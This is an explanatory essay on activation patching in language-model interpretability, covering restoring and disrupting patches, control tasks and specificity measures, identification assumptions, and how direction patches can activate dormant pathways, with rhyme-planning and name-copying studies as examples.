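# Activation patching and control tasks: how strong is the evidence that a function has been located?

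## Activation patching and what it means to locate a function

Activation patching is a method for finding out which internal parts of a neural network affect a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes, then runs it on a second input, replaces the corresponding numbers with the saved ones, and measures how the output changes. The method, whose other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute internally. Most of its users study language models. When overwriting one small part changes the answer a great deal, they often conclude that the network carries out some function there, such as recalling a fact or choosing a rhyme. This is a claim of *functional localisation*. It goes further than the measurement, and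 how much further depends on experimental details that are easy to overlook.

### The parts that a patch replaces

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), each at its own position, and computes a score for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers then update these lists, one layer after another. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers.

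The list of numbers at a position between layers is called the residual stream at that position. Two kinds of components add to it. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, so the list at the last word of a sentence can contain information about the first word. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks, then transform the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into scores, called logits, and a fixed formula converts those into probabilities.

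Any of these intermediate numbers is an *activation*, and the place where a researcher patches is the *site*. Sites can be coarse or fine. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to the method, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP or attention head, and single neurons. They advise starting with coarse sites and moving to finer ones.

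### Two prompts, three runs

The textbook case uses two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which are the running example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023).

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. This is the *donor run*, and its answer is "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output. This is the *receiving run*, and its answer is "Rome".
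3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen site replace the activation with the one from the donor run. The model computes everything after that point as usual, from the altered value.

Repeating the third run for every layer, head or position gives a map of where patching changes the output. Many papers use the terms "clean" and "corrupted" for the runs, while others use "source" and "base".

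To put a number on the result, the researcher picks an output measure. A common choice is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The *patching effect* is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

patching effect = (patched − receiving) / (donor − receiving)

Suppose the difference is 3 in the donor run, −1 in the receiving run and 2 after the patch. The patch moved the difference by 3, and the gap between the two runs is 4, so the effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means that the patched model favours "Paris" as strongly as the donor run did. The effect is negative when a patch pushes the output away from the donor's answer.

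The formula gives the same effect for the same change in the score difference, whatever caused the change. If a patch disrupts the computation so that every city gets the same score, the difference is 0 and the effect is 0.25, even though the patch transferred no information about Paris. If the differences in the two unpatched runs had been 3 and −3, the same disruption would have given an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend looking at each answer's score separately. *Test, then Route* (2026), which uses the same formula, adds a safeguard by counting a patch as having flipped the model's choice between two labels only if those labels still hold at least 0.30 of the total probability.

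### Restoring and disrupting

Either prompt can be the donor. In a *restoring* patch (papers often write "denoising"), the researcher copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour under study into one that lacks it, and looks for those that bring it back. In a *disrupting* patch ("noising"), the researcher copies in the opposite direction and looks for activations that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why the two methods can identify different activations.

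If two heads do the same job and either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one does nothing because the other still works. If the model instead needs different information from each head, such as the landmark from one and the fact that the requested answer is a city from the other, restoring one does nothing because the other is still wrong, while disrupting either one ruins the answer.

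| | Restore one head | Disrupt one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Answer returns | No change |
| The model needs both heads | No change | Answer breaks |

A restoring patch tests whether an activation is sufficient in that context, and a disrupting patch tests whether it is necessary. A null result from one means little until someone has tried the other. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of the method for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere in the model. If two heads were jointly necessary, restoring either one alone would leave the output unchanged, and this reading would wrongly rule out both.

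Redundancy causes the same trouble when researchers compare patching with *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution or replacing it with a constant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that there are sets of two or more components in which patching any single component flips the output but ablating any single one does not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that redundancy also affects the search for circuits, the subsets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, because search methods that rely on disrupting patches cannot recover a redundant group in full. In real models, some heads become active only after another head is damaged. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, which makes the damaged head look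 less than a third as important as it is.

Restoring patches can also mislead about where a function is located, because a large effect at a late site is compatible with most of the computation having happened earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer completely, because its saved activation already includes the effect of the head's copying.

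### What the prompt pair and the output measure decide

A patch can only carry over what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples. If the donor for "The Colosseum is in" is its Italian equivalent, the patches that matter will trace the language of the prompt. If the donor is "The Louvre is in", they trace the landmark. If both prompts name the Colosseum, but one asks for its city and the other for its country, they trace which attribute is requested. Patching does not reveal machinery that works the same way in both runs, however much the model depends on it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

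This is also why researchers try to make the two prompts as alike as they can. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, a study of rhyming poems, Jacopin (2026) uses donor and receiving poems that are identical except for one rhyming word. He explains that if the donor were an unrelated poem, a patch at the end of the prompt would transfer that poem's whole context, and a changed rhyme would show only that the context had been transferred.

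Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of corruption matters by testing GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they corrupted a factual prompt about a landmark either by swapping the landmark for another one or by adding random noise to its representation. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend swapping.

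The choice of output measure can also change which components appear important. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects at the last token of the landmark's name with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The probability result would therefore strongly support the view that the model retrieves facts at the last token of the name, while the logit difference would give it rather little support. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the sentences about John and Mary, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the receiving run, so patching could lower it by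 at most that much on average, and one of two heads with a known negative influence went undetected.

Some patches have a guaranteed result. Suppose the prompts differ in a single word, and the researcher patches that word's position at every layer. The other positions start out identical, and at each layer they receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so the output must equal the donor's. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this by induction over the layers and notes that the proof does not depend on anything the model has learned. Perfect recovery in such an experiment confirms only that the software works.

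Patching one of the first layers at a word that differs between the prompts is close to replacing that word in the input, because the model has barely begun to process it. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes its early patches at the differing words this way. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) treats some of its first-layer results as upper bounds and does not attribute them to any component.

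### A rhyme-planning study

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether language models settle on a rhyme before they write the line that ends with it. They gave fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a couplet, for example "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and let each model write the second line. The donor prompt was the same except that "fear" replaced "fright". The other four word pairs were doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night and grief/pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning but differ in sound, so a shift in the rhyme is hard to attribute to a change of topic.

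They patched the residual stream one layer at a time at two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it (the newline token). The newline is of interest because it comes between the rhyme word and the first word of the new line, and earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had reported evidence of a plan there. For each pair and layer, they sampled the second line 20 times and counted how many samples ended on a rhyme for the donor's word. After one successful patch, the line about fright continued "and hoped that someone would appear."

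The highest rates were 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. These are shares of completions, so they are not on the same scale as the 0.75 calculated above. They come from the fright/fear pair alone, with 100 samples per layer, and each is the best result among more than sixty layers. Averaged over all five pairs, the peak for Qwen3-32B falls to 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.93. Most importantly, both rates come from patching at the last word, where patching an early layer is almost the same as giving the model a different word. Four of the five successful completions that Ma and Rui print come from patches at layers 0 to 2.

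Patching the newline is the test that bears on planning, and its results differed between models. In Gemma-3-27B, the rate reached 0.63 at layer 33 (interval 0.48 to 0.78), with individual pairs ranging from 0.40 to 0.90. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply as the newline's effect rose. In the other thirteen models, patching the newline had almost no effect. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma-3-27B transfers the rhyme information to the newline, and that the others keep using the rhyme word itself as they write.

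Ma and Rui also patched the last word at all layers together, which should give an approximate ceiling for judging the newline patch's 0.63. The prompts in a pair differ only in that word, so by the induction argument this patch should come very near to running the donor's prompt. Its rates over five pairs (85% in Gemma-3-27B, 76% in Qwen3-32B) should then be roughly how often these models produce the donor's rhyme when given the donor's prompt. Against a ceiling of 85%, the newline patch closes about three quarters of the gap. With only five pairs this is a loose estimate, but the effect is substantial.

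Ma and Rui then looked for the heads responsible. Patching any single head at the newline produced no measurable shift, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word still gave rates near zero. With five, the rate rose to 46%. The model may need several of these heads at once, as in the second row of the table above, or each head may have a small effect that goes undetected because the measure only records whether a line rhymes. Heimersheim and Nanda caution against all-or-nothing measures for this reason, and the published rates do not show which explanation is right.

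Ma and Rui ran two controls for the peaks at the last word. In one, they replaced the activation with a vector of zeros. In the other, they replaced it with the activation from the same position in an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Both controls gave rates near zero, with a 95% upper bound of 0.17 or less at every layer.

### Three claims that a large effect may support

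The first is that the site carries the relevant information, which patching supports well. If patching in activations from the "fear" run produces rhymes for "fear", and patching in zeros or activations from a sentence about the weather does not, then the patched activation must contain something that distinguishes the two words. This is expected at the last word, because that is where the word appears, so the result is more informative at the newline.

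A second and stronger claim is that the model uses the information at that site. The rhyme results show that information can be present with little sign that the model uses it. Ma and Rui trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the coming rhyme word from an activation. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the new line, yet newline patches barely moved the rhyme. Jacopin found the same pattern in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The newline activations differed between his paired poems, so they held some information about the word before. When he replaced them at every layer, the rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without a patch, and the design could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The patch had a small effect on how the new line began, which was with the donor's rhyme word 33 times,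 compared with 4 without a patch.

There is better evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses the state at the newline. In the newline experiment, the last word remained "fright" at every layer, yet most of the second lines rhymed with "fear", so the newline influenced later computation more than the word itself did. But a patch can also act through a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal processing. Ma and Rui acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they leave open whether the model uses the newline state in ordinary generation or responds to it only when it is patched in.

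Most readers care about the third claim, that the site performs the specific function, here planning a rhyme, and not some more general job that rhyming draws on. Neither control tests this claim. The controls rule out the possibility that patching merely disturbs the model, which was already an unlikely explanation because a damaged model will seldom rhyme with "fear" by accident. A site might only keep the last word of a line available for later use. Patching it from the "fear" run would produce rhymes for "fear", while patching in zeros or activations from the weather sentence would not. The site would pass both tests with the same numbers, yet have no special connection to rhyme, let alone to planning.

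More general readings of this kind are also possible in the rhyme case. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B, a direction in its activations, that responds to words ending in "-ight" generally and also to the newline after the first line of a couplet. The response to "-ight" words suggests a general record of how a word sounds. However, the feature stays off at the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due, which favours something more specific to couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced the components behind rhyming words in Qwen3 models and found that the models begin the second line "with little planning", with features for the approaching end of the line becoming active about halfway through. If so, the model goes back to the rhyme word when a rhyme is due. The 0.90 result in Qwen3-32B fits that account, because it locates the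 word that the rhyme depends on. Ma and Rui do not count it as planning either.

The gap between the second and third claims can be wide even when the other evidence is good. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied an attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed to select the operation in problems about clock times. Removing a set of five heads led by this one hurt performance on these problems far more than on any other kind, and restoring the head's own activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. Copying the activation from another subtraction problem raised it even more, by 1.338. The rise came from broad context that the head carried over from the donor prompt, not from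 the operation.

*Weight Patching* (2026) holds that a large patching effect marks a component as important in forming, routing or restoring a signal, but does not establish that the component's own parameters implement the capability. For example, the five heads in Gemma-3-27B bring rhyme information to the newline, but moving information this way could serve many purposes. To show that it serves rhyme in particular, one would have to repeat the patches on a *control task*, in which the model needs the last word of the first line for something other than a rhyme.

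## What a control task of the same structure can show

The term "control task" comes from work on probes like those Ma and Rui trained on activations. A probe that predicts well may have found the information in the activation, or it may have learned the task itself from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell these apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, an early language model. One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories.

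For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so each tag was about as common as in the real task. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

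A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the first could have done nearly as well by memorising. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which would explain its small lead in accuracy.

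This reasoning assumes that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption by running three probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. If the assumption were right, each probe's accuracy on the control task should have been similar in both. Accuracy was lower on the random copy for all three, and for a probe that works by prompting the model it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. The trained model's activations evidently made the random labels easier to learn. The prompting probe had the lowest selectivity of the three, but it also learned the least about real tags from the random copy, which suggests that it was the least able to learn the task by itself. A probe can therefore have low selectivity even if it has little ability to learn the task without the model's help.

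Later work has adapted the control labels to test other explanations of a probe's accuracy. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text outperform this control.

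### What patching needs instead

In a patching experiment, the model itself performs the control task, so the task cannot rely on arbitrary labels the model was never taught. There is no probe that could have memorised the answers, and the competing explanation is instead that the site does a more general job, such as keeping an earlier word available. An *isomorphic control task* tests this by keeping the form and steps of the target task but leaving out the function under study.

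For the rhyme experiment, such a task might ask for two lines in which the second ends on the opposite of the first line's last word. A first line ending in "hot" would call for a second line ending in "cold", and the donor prompt could end in "tall". The model would still have to register the last word, write a new line and finish it with a word that depends on the earlier one, but sound would no longer matter. If patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B changed the opposites as often as it changed the rhymes, the newline state would look like a general record of the last word. If the patch changed only the rhymes, the case that the state has something to do with rhyme would be stronger, provided nothing else about the two tasks could explain the difference.

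Prompt length is the easiest property to match, but a mismatch can still invalidate a comparison. Researchers identify a site partly by its position, and in a longer prompt the same position may hold a word with a different role. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model that explains its answer reuses the computation behind that answer. The prompts contained a hint naming a wrong option. In an early version of one experiment, the comparison prompts left the hint out, which shifted every later word and made the comparison invalid. Eftekharizadeh then replaced the hint with neutral text of the same length.

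The form of the answer matters as well. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that affect moral judgments. Their original control prompts, about things like the weather, differed from the moral ones in subject, in the phrase before the answer and in the possible answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average patching effect over all 512 heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral prompts as on these controls. The ratio fell to 1.03 when the controls were judgments by standards other than morality, with the same final phrase, "is morally", and the same answer words. The pilot doesn't show which of the three differences inflated the first ratio, but the moral content of the prompts was not the cause.

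A control task should also be about as difficult as the target task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that patching success varies sharply between tasks and links this to how easy each task is for the model. A weak effect on a hard control task might therefore reflect the task's difficulty. If the model fails the task altogether, there may be no measurable performance for a patch to change.

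Intermediate steps are the hardest to match, because researchers rarely know in advance which steps a model takes. They can match only the steps that a person would use to describe the task. A model might look up the opposite of "hot" as soon as it reaches the newline but not search for a rhyme until the line is nearly over. The two tasks would then have the same structure as described but different structures inside the model. The control might also accidentally include the function it is meant to exclude. "Increase" and "decrease" are opposites that rhyme, so researchers would have to exclude that pair.

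Eftekharizadeh concludes that no control can match everything except the variable of interest, and that claiming otherwise hides the remaining differences. Eftekharizadeh recommends matching what matters for the inference, removing the variable, and then measuring and reporting those differences.

### Other comparisons with similar names

"Isomorphic control" is not a settled term. Papers also write "matched control", which they use for several kinds of comparison. In Quirke's study of clock arithmetic, one matched control was a donor prompt that required the same operation as the receiving prompt. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses the term for sets of comparison heads, some drawn from the same layers as the heads under study. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), the real patch must outperform two "negative controls":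 a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and a random set of heads patched at the same positions.

| What the control changes | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The donor | Other donors would have moved the answer just as much |
| The site | Patching other sites would have had the same effect |
| The task | The site does a job that other tasks also need |

In one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, the donor activations came from the run in which the model answered the question and were patched into the run in which it explained its answer. The patch shifted the output measure by 0.194 when the donor's hint named the original option and by 0.189 when it named a different one. Almost all of the effect was therefore independent of what the hint said, which is strong evidence that the patch had not carried over the hint's content. Changing the donor does not show whether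 the site also serves other tasks, which only a change of task can test.

### The specificity contrast

Suppose a patch has a larger effect on the target task than on the control task. The site may be special, or patches may have larger effects on the target task almost everywhere, as they did in the first comparison by Liga and colleagues. A fair measure of *specificity* therefore subtracts the difference at other sites:

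specificity = (effect on target − effect on control) at the site − average of (effect on target − effect on control) over comparison sites

In a made-up example, patching a site closes 0.60 of the gap on the target task and 0.35 on the control task, a difference of 0.25. At the comparison sites, the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, a difference of 0.20. The site's specificity is only 0.05, because four fifths of its difference between the tasks is common to the other sites. Liga and colleagues deal with the same problem by expressing each head's effect as a share of the total over all heads.

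Huang's analysis makes a similar comparison, but with ablation. It covers five heads in GPT-2 small that were important for copying a word from a repeated sequence, and uses simple addition as the control task. Ablating one of these heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.139 more on copying than on addition. The same difference averaged 0.011 over 1,000 random sets of five heads, which gives a specificity of 0.128.

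Ninety per cent of the random sets had differences between −0.130 and 0.163, and about 8% had a difference at least as large as the 0.128 of the five selected heads. When Huang repeated the experiment with more examples, the selected heads' difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The study therefore gives little evidence that the heads are specific to copying. Addition also has a different structure from copying, so even a clear difference between the tasks would have had several possible explanations.

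The choice of comparison sites can bias the result in either direction. If they include other parts of the mechanism under study, patching them will also affect the target task more than the control task, and the subtraction will hide some of the selected site's specificity. If they come from layers where patches hardly affect either task, the subtraction will remove almost nothing, and a general tendency for patches to affect the target task more will look like a property of the selected site. Huang's layer-matched sets guard against both problems because they exclude all five selected heads and take as many heads from each layer as the selected set does. However, the specificity analysis used sets drawn from the whole model.

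The formula also treats an effect of 0.3 as equivalent on both tasks. When the gap between the unpatched runs on the control task is small, a slight change in the output can produce a large effect. Researchers who use the contrast should also report the gap for each task.

### What the result should do to one's beliefs

A *dedicated* mechanism serves only the named function, while a *shared* one serves many tasks of similar structure. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how well a control task can distinguish the two.

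Suppose that patching a site with either kind of mechanism would affect the target task with probability 0.9. The strength of evidence for one explanation over another is the probability of the result under the first divided by its probability under the second. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so someone who considered the two explanations equally likely before patching should still consider them equally likely afterwards.

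When patching affects the target task, a control task can show whether it affects both tasks or only the target. An effect on the target task alone is more likely if the mechanism is dedicated to that task, and an effect on both is more likely if the mechanism is shared. How much more likely depends on how well the tasks match.

| Result | Probability if dedicated | Probability if shared | Ratio |
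|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on target, no control task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Target only, well-matched control | 0.75 | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| Both tasks, well-matched control | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Target only, poorly matched control | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Both tasks, poorly matched control | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

With a well-matched control, an effect on the target task alone raises the probability of a dedicated mechanism from 50% to 88%. With a poorly matched control, the same result raises it only to 60%, because a shared mechanism can easily produce that result too, for example if the control task is too hard for the model or does not need the step that the site performs. An effect on both tasks lowers the probability to 16% with the well-matched control and to 27% with the poorly matched one.

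Patching a dedicated mechanism could still affect both tasks, so the table gives that outcome a probability of 0.15. The control task may use the function after all, or the patch may disturb something that both tasks need.

The ratio of 7.5 depends mostly on the 0.10, the probability that a shared mechanism would affect only the target task. If that probability were 0.25, the ratio would fall to 3. Researchers cannot measure it in the experiment and have to argue for it from how well the tasks match. They can partly check the match by comparing the average effect over all sites. Few sites are likely to be dedicated to the function, so the averages on the two tasks should be similar. By this test, the second set of controls that Liga and colleagues used (a ratio of 1.03) is much better than the first (2.25). However, tasks with similar averages can still differ at the site being tested.

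The calculation also leaves out some possibilities. A site might do a job that both tasks need and contribute a little extra to one of them. A patch might also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, in which case neither outcome would be much evidence about ordinary processing.

### Why a closer match is not always enough

If two tasks need the same steps, a model is unlikely to develop a separate mechanism for each, so most people would expect an effect on both. An effect on the target task alone would support a stronger claim than it would with a less similar control, because it would distinguish the function even from closely related ones. But that claim is also less likely to be true before the test. If the probability of a dedicated mechanism starts at 20% instead of 50%, the ratio of 7.5 raises it to 65%.

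Equal effects on both tasks are evidence against specificity, but they do not show that the site is irrelevant to the target task. If the newline state in Gemma-3-27B were used for opposites as well as rhymes, the model might still rely on it for every rhyme, but "keeps the last word available" would describe its function better than "plans a rhyme".

What the control shows also depends on how the researcher defines the function. The opposites task doesn't involve rhyme, but the model might still select the final word in advance. If patching affected both tasks equally, that would be evidence against a mechanism for rhyme but compatible with a general mechanism for planning. To test for planning, the researcher would need a control task that requires the model to use the last word of the first line, but in which selecting the next line's ending early doesn't help.

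A looser match makes a difference between tasks easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Other kinds of control have the same problem. Of the four models that Eftekharizadeh tested, only Llama-3.2-1B met the study's criterion for specificity, on one measure. Eftekharizadeh reports two alternative explanations for this success. The real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts. The two versions of the hint also differed in a second way, in that one agreed with the answer the model had to explain and the other contradicted it.

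Eftekharizadeh treats passing a control as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim, and failing one as showing only that the claim is "not established". This reading of a failure is sensible when the measurement is noisy or when the model may use some other site. It is too cautious when precise measurements show equal effects on two well-matched tasks, because that is evidence that the site is shared.

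### Stating the assumptions

Whether a control task supports a claim of localisation thus depends on conditions that the data do not reveal. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers which make causal claims should state such conditions. They call them *identification assumptions*, a term from econometrics for what must be true for the data to determine the causal answer. For activation patching, they list three: the components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant parallel ones, and the output measure must capture the property of interest. They ask authors to number their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

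Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A large patching effect shows that the intervention changed the output, but not why that change should be evidence for one mechanism over another. In the rhyme example, a site that only keeps the last word available could satisfy all three of their assumptions. A paper that relies on a control task should therefore also state why the control lacks the function, and why the model should be expected to perform the other steps in the same way.

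Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the result does not show how common the problem is. A larger audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would seldom reveal whether a paper had one.

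Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask when claims about a model's internals will generalise. They use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that cannot be distinguished by the available evidence. In the probability example, dedicated and shared mechanisms form such a class if the only evidence is an effect on the target task. A control task can separate them to the extent that the two explanations predict different results on it.

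Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they treat a restoring patch as evidence of sufficiency only, and they recommend adding disrupting patches as a practical step. To call some components *the* mechanism, one would also have to rule out other pathways that could do the same job. They also argue that necessity claims are about what would have happened on a particular prompt and are largely unverifiable without further structure. This seems too pessimistic for a single network, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the component disrupted. The result still depends on what they put in the component's place, which is an assumption worth stating.

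Lin and Liu want authors who make causal claims to disclose the assumptions behind them. They say that authors who see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science can avoid the requirement by not making such claims. They ask only for the assumptions that an experiment already needs, which is their answer to anyone who thinks formal disclosure is premature. They accept that the statements could become boilerplate, and they leave reviewers to judge which are serious.

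The best reply is the pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), that researchers should choose practical test tasks on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, and judge a method by its results on those tasks. If intervening at a site reliably stops a harmful behaviour on new prompts, it may not matter whether the site is dedicated to that behaviour or whether anyone has described its role correctly. Demanding a full list of causal assumptions could delay useful work, and the list might still be wrong.

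Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed there but fail in the setting that matters. They cite probes built on features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler parts. These probes stopped working when the data changed.

The pragmatic reply is convincing when the aim is to control a behaviour and the tests cover the conditions of use. It does not support the claim that a function has been located, because an intervention can control a behaviour through a mechanism that other tasks share. This can matter in practice too, since someone who disables a site to stop one behaviour would have to measure the effect on similar tasks to know whether the model can still perform them.

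## Facts and names: interventions that succeed at the wrong place

Work on factual recall shows why people might infer a function's location from the ability to control it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used patching to investigate where a model recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. The paper also introduced ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. If changing a layer makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, people may naturally conclude that the layer stored the original fact.

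Hase and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that ROME also worked in layers where patching gave no sign that the model stored the fact. So the layers that patching identified did not predict where an edit would work best. Either patching missed layers that store the fact, or an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store it.

Work on a different task provided a mechanism for the second possibility. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) had used patching to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. In the proposed circuit, as summarised in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), four heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal to the last word position, mostly about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called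 name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a patch inside that MLP that appeared to control the signal.

### How a patch can open an unused pathway

The patch changed a single *direction* in the MLP's activation. Researchers patch directions because there is much evidence that models represent features as combinations of many neurons. A direction v is a list of numbers with length 1, and its product with an activation (multiply matching entries and add) gives the activation's position along it. The patch gives the receiving activation the donor's position along v and leaves everything else alone:

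patched = receiving + (v·donor − v·receiving) v

Suppose a site holds two numbers, and later computation uses only the second. The site's state is (−1, 0) on the receiving prompt and (1, 0) on the donor prompt. Patching the whole site changes the first number but leaves the second at 0, so the output does not change.

Now we patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The donor's position along v is 1/√2 and the receiving state's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the receiving state (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. The patch has turned a difference in a number the model ignores into a change in one that was inactive.

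In a real model, some other route must carry the information that normally determines the answer. The toy network Makelov and colleagues built has such a route, shown here as a third number that bypasses the site. The output is the third number plus twice the second.

| | First | Second | Third (bypass) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Donor run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
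| Patch the whole site | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch the site along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Patch the bypass | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching along v closes the whole gap between the runs, so its patching effect is 1. Patching the bypass, which does carry the information, has the same effect, so the two patches can't be distinguished by their outputs.

Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction *causally disconnected* and the second's *dormant*. An MLP can have many directions of both kinds. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 internal numbers and then converts them into the 768 that it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions are disconnected. Activations along some directions within those dimensions will still differ between the prompts, because the MLP's input differs.

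A researcher is unlikely to pick such a mixed direction by accident, but a search can find it. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired answers, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS twice on GPT-2 small, looking for the signal about which name came first. They searched once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after that layer, both times at the last word position. The donor and receiving prompts differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause, so the right answer was the same in both, and a successful patch would make the model choose the wrong name. The template, names, objects and places in the test prompts did not appear in the training prompts.

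Each patch's effect was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
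| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

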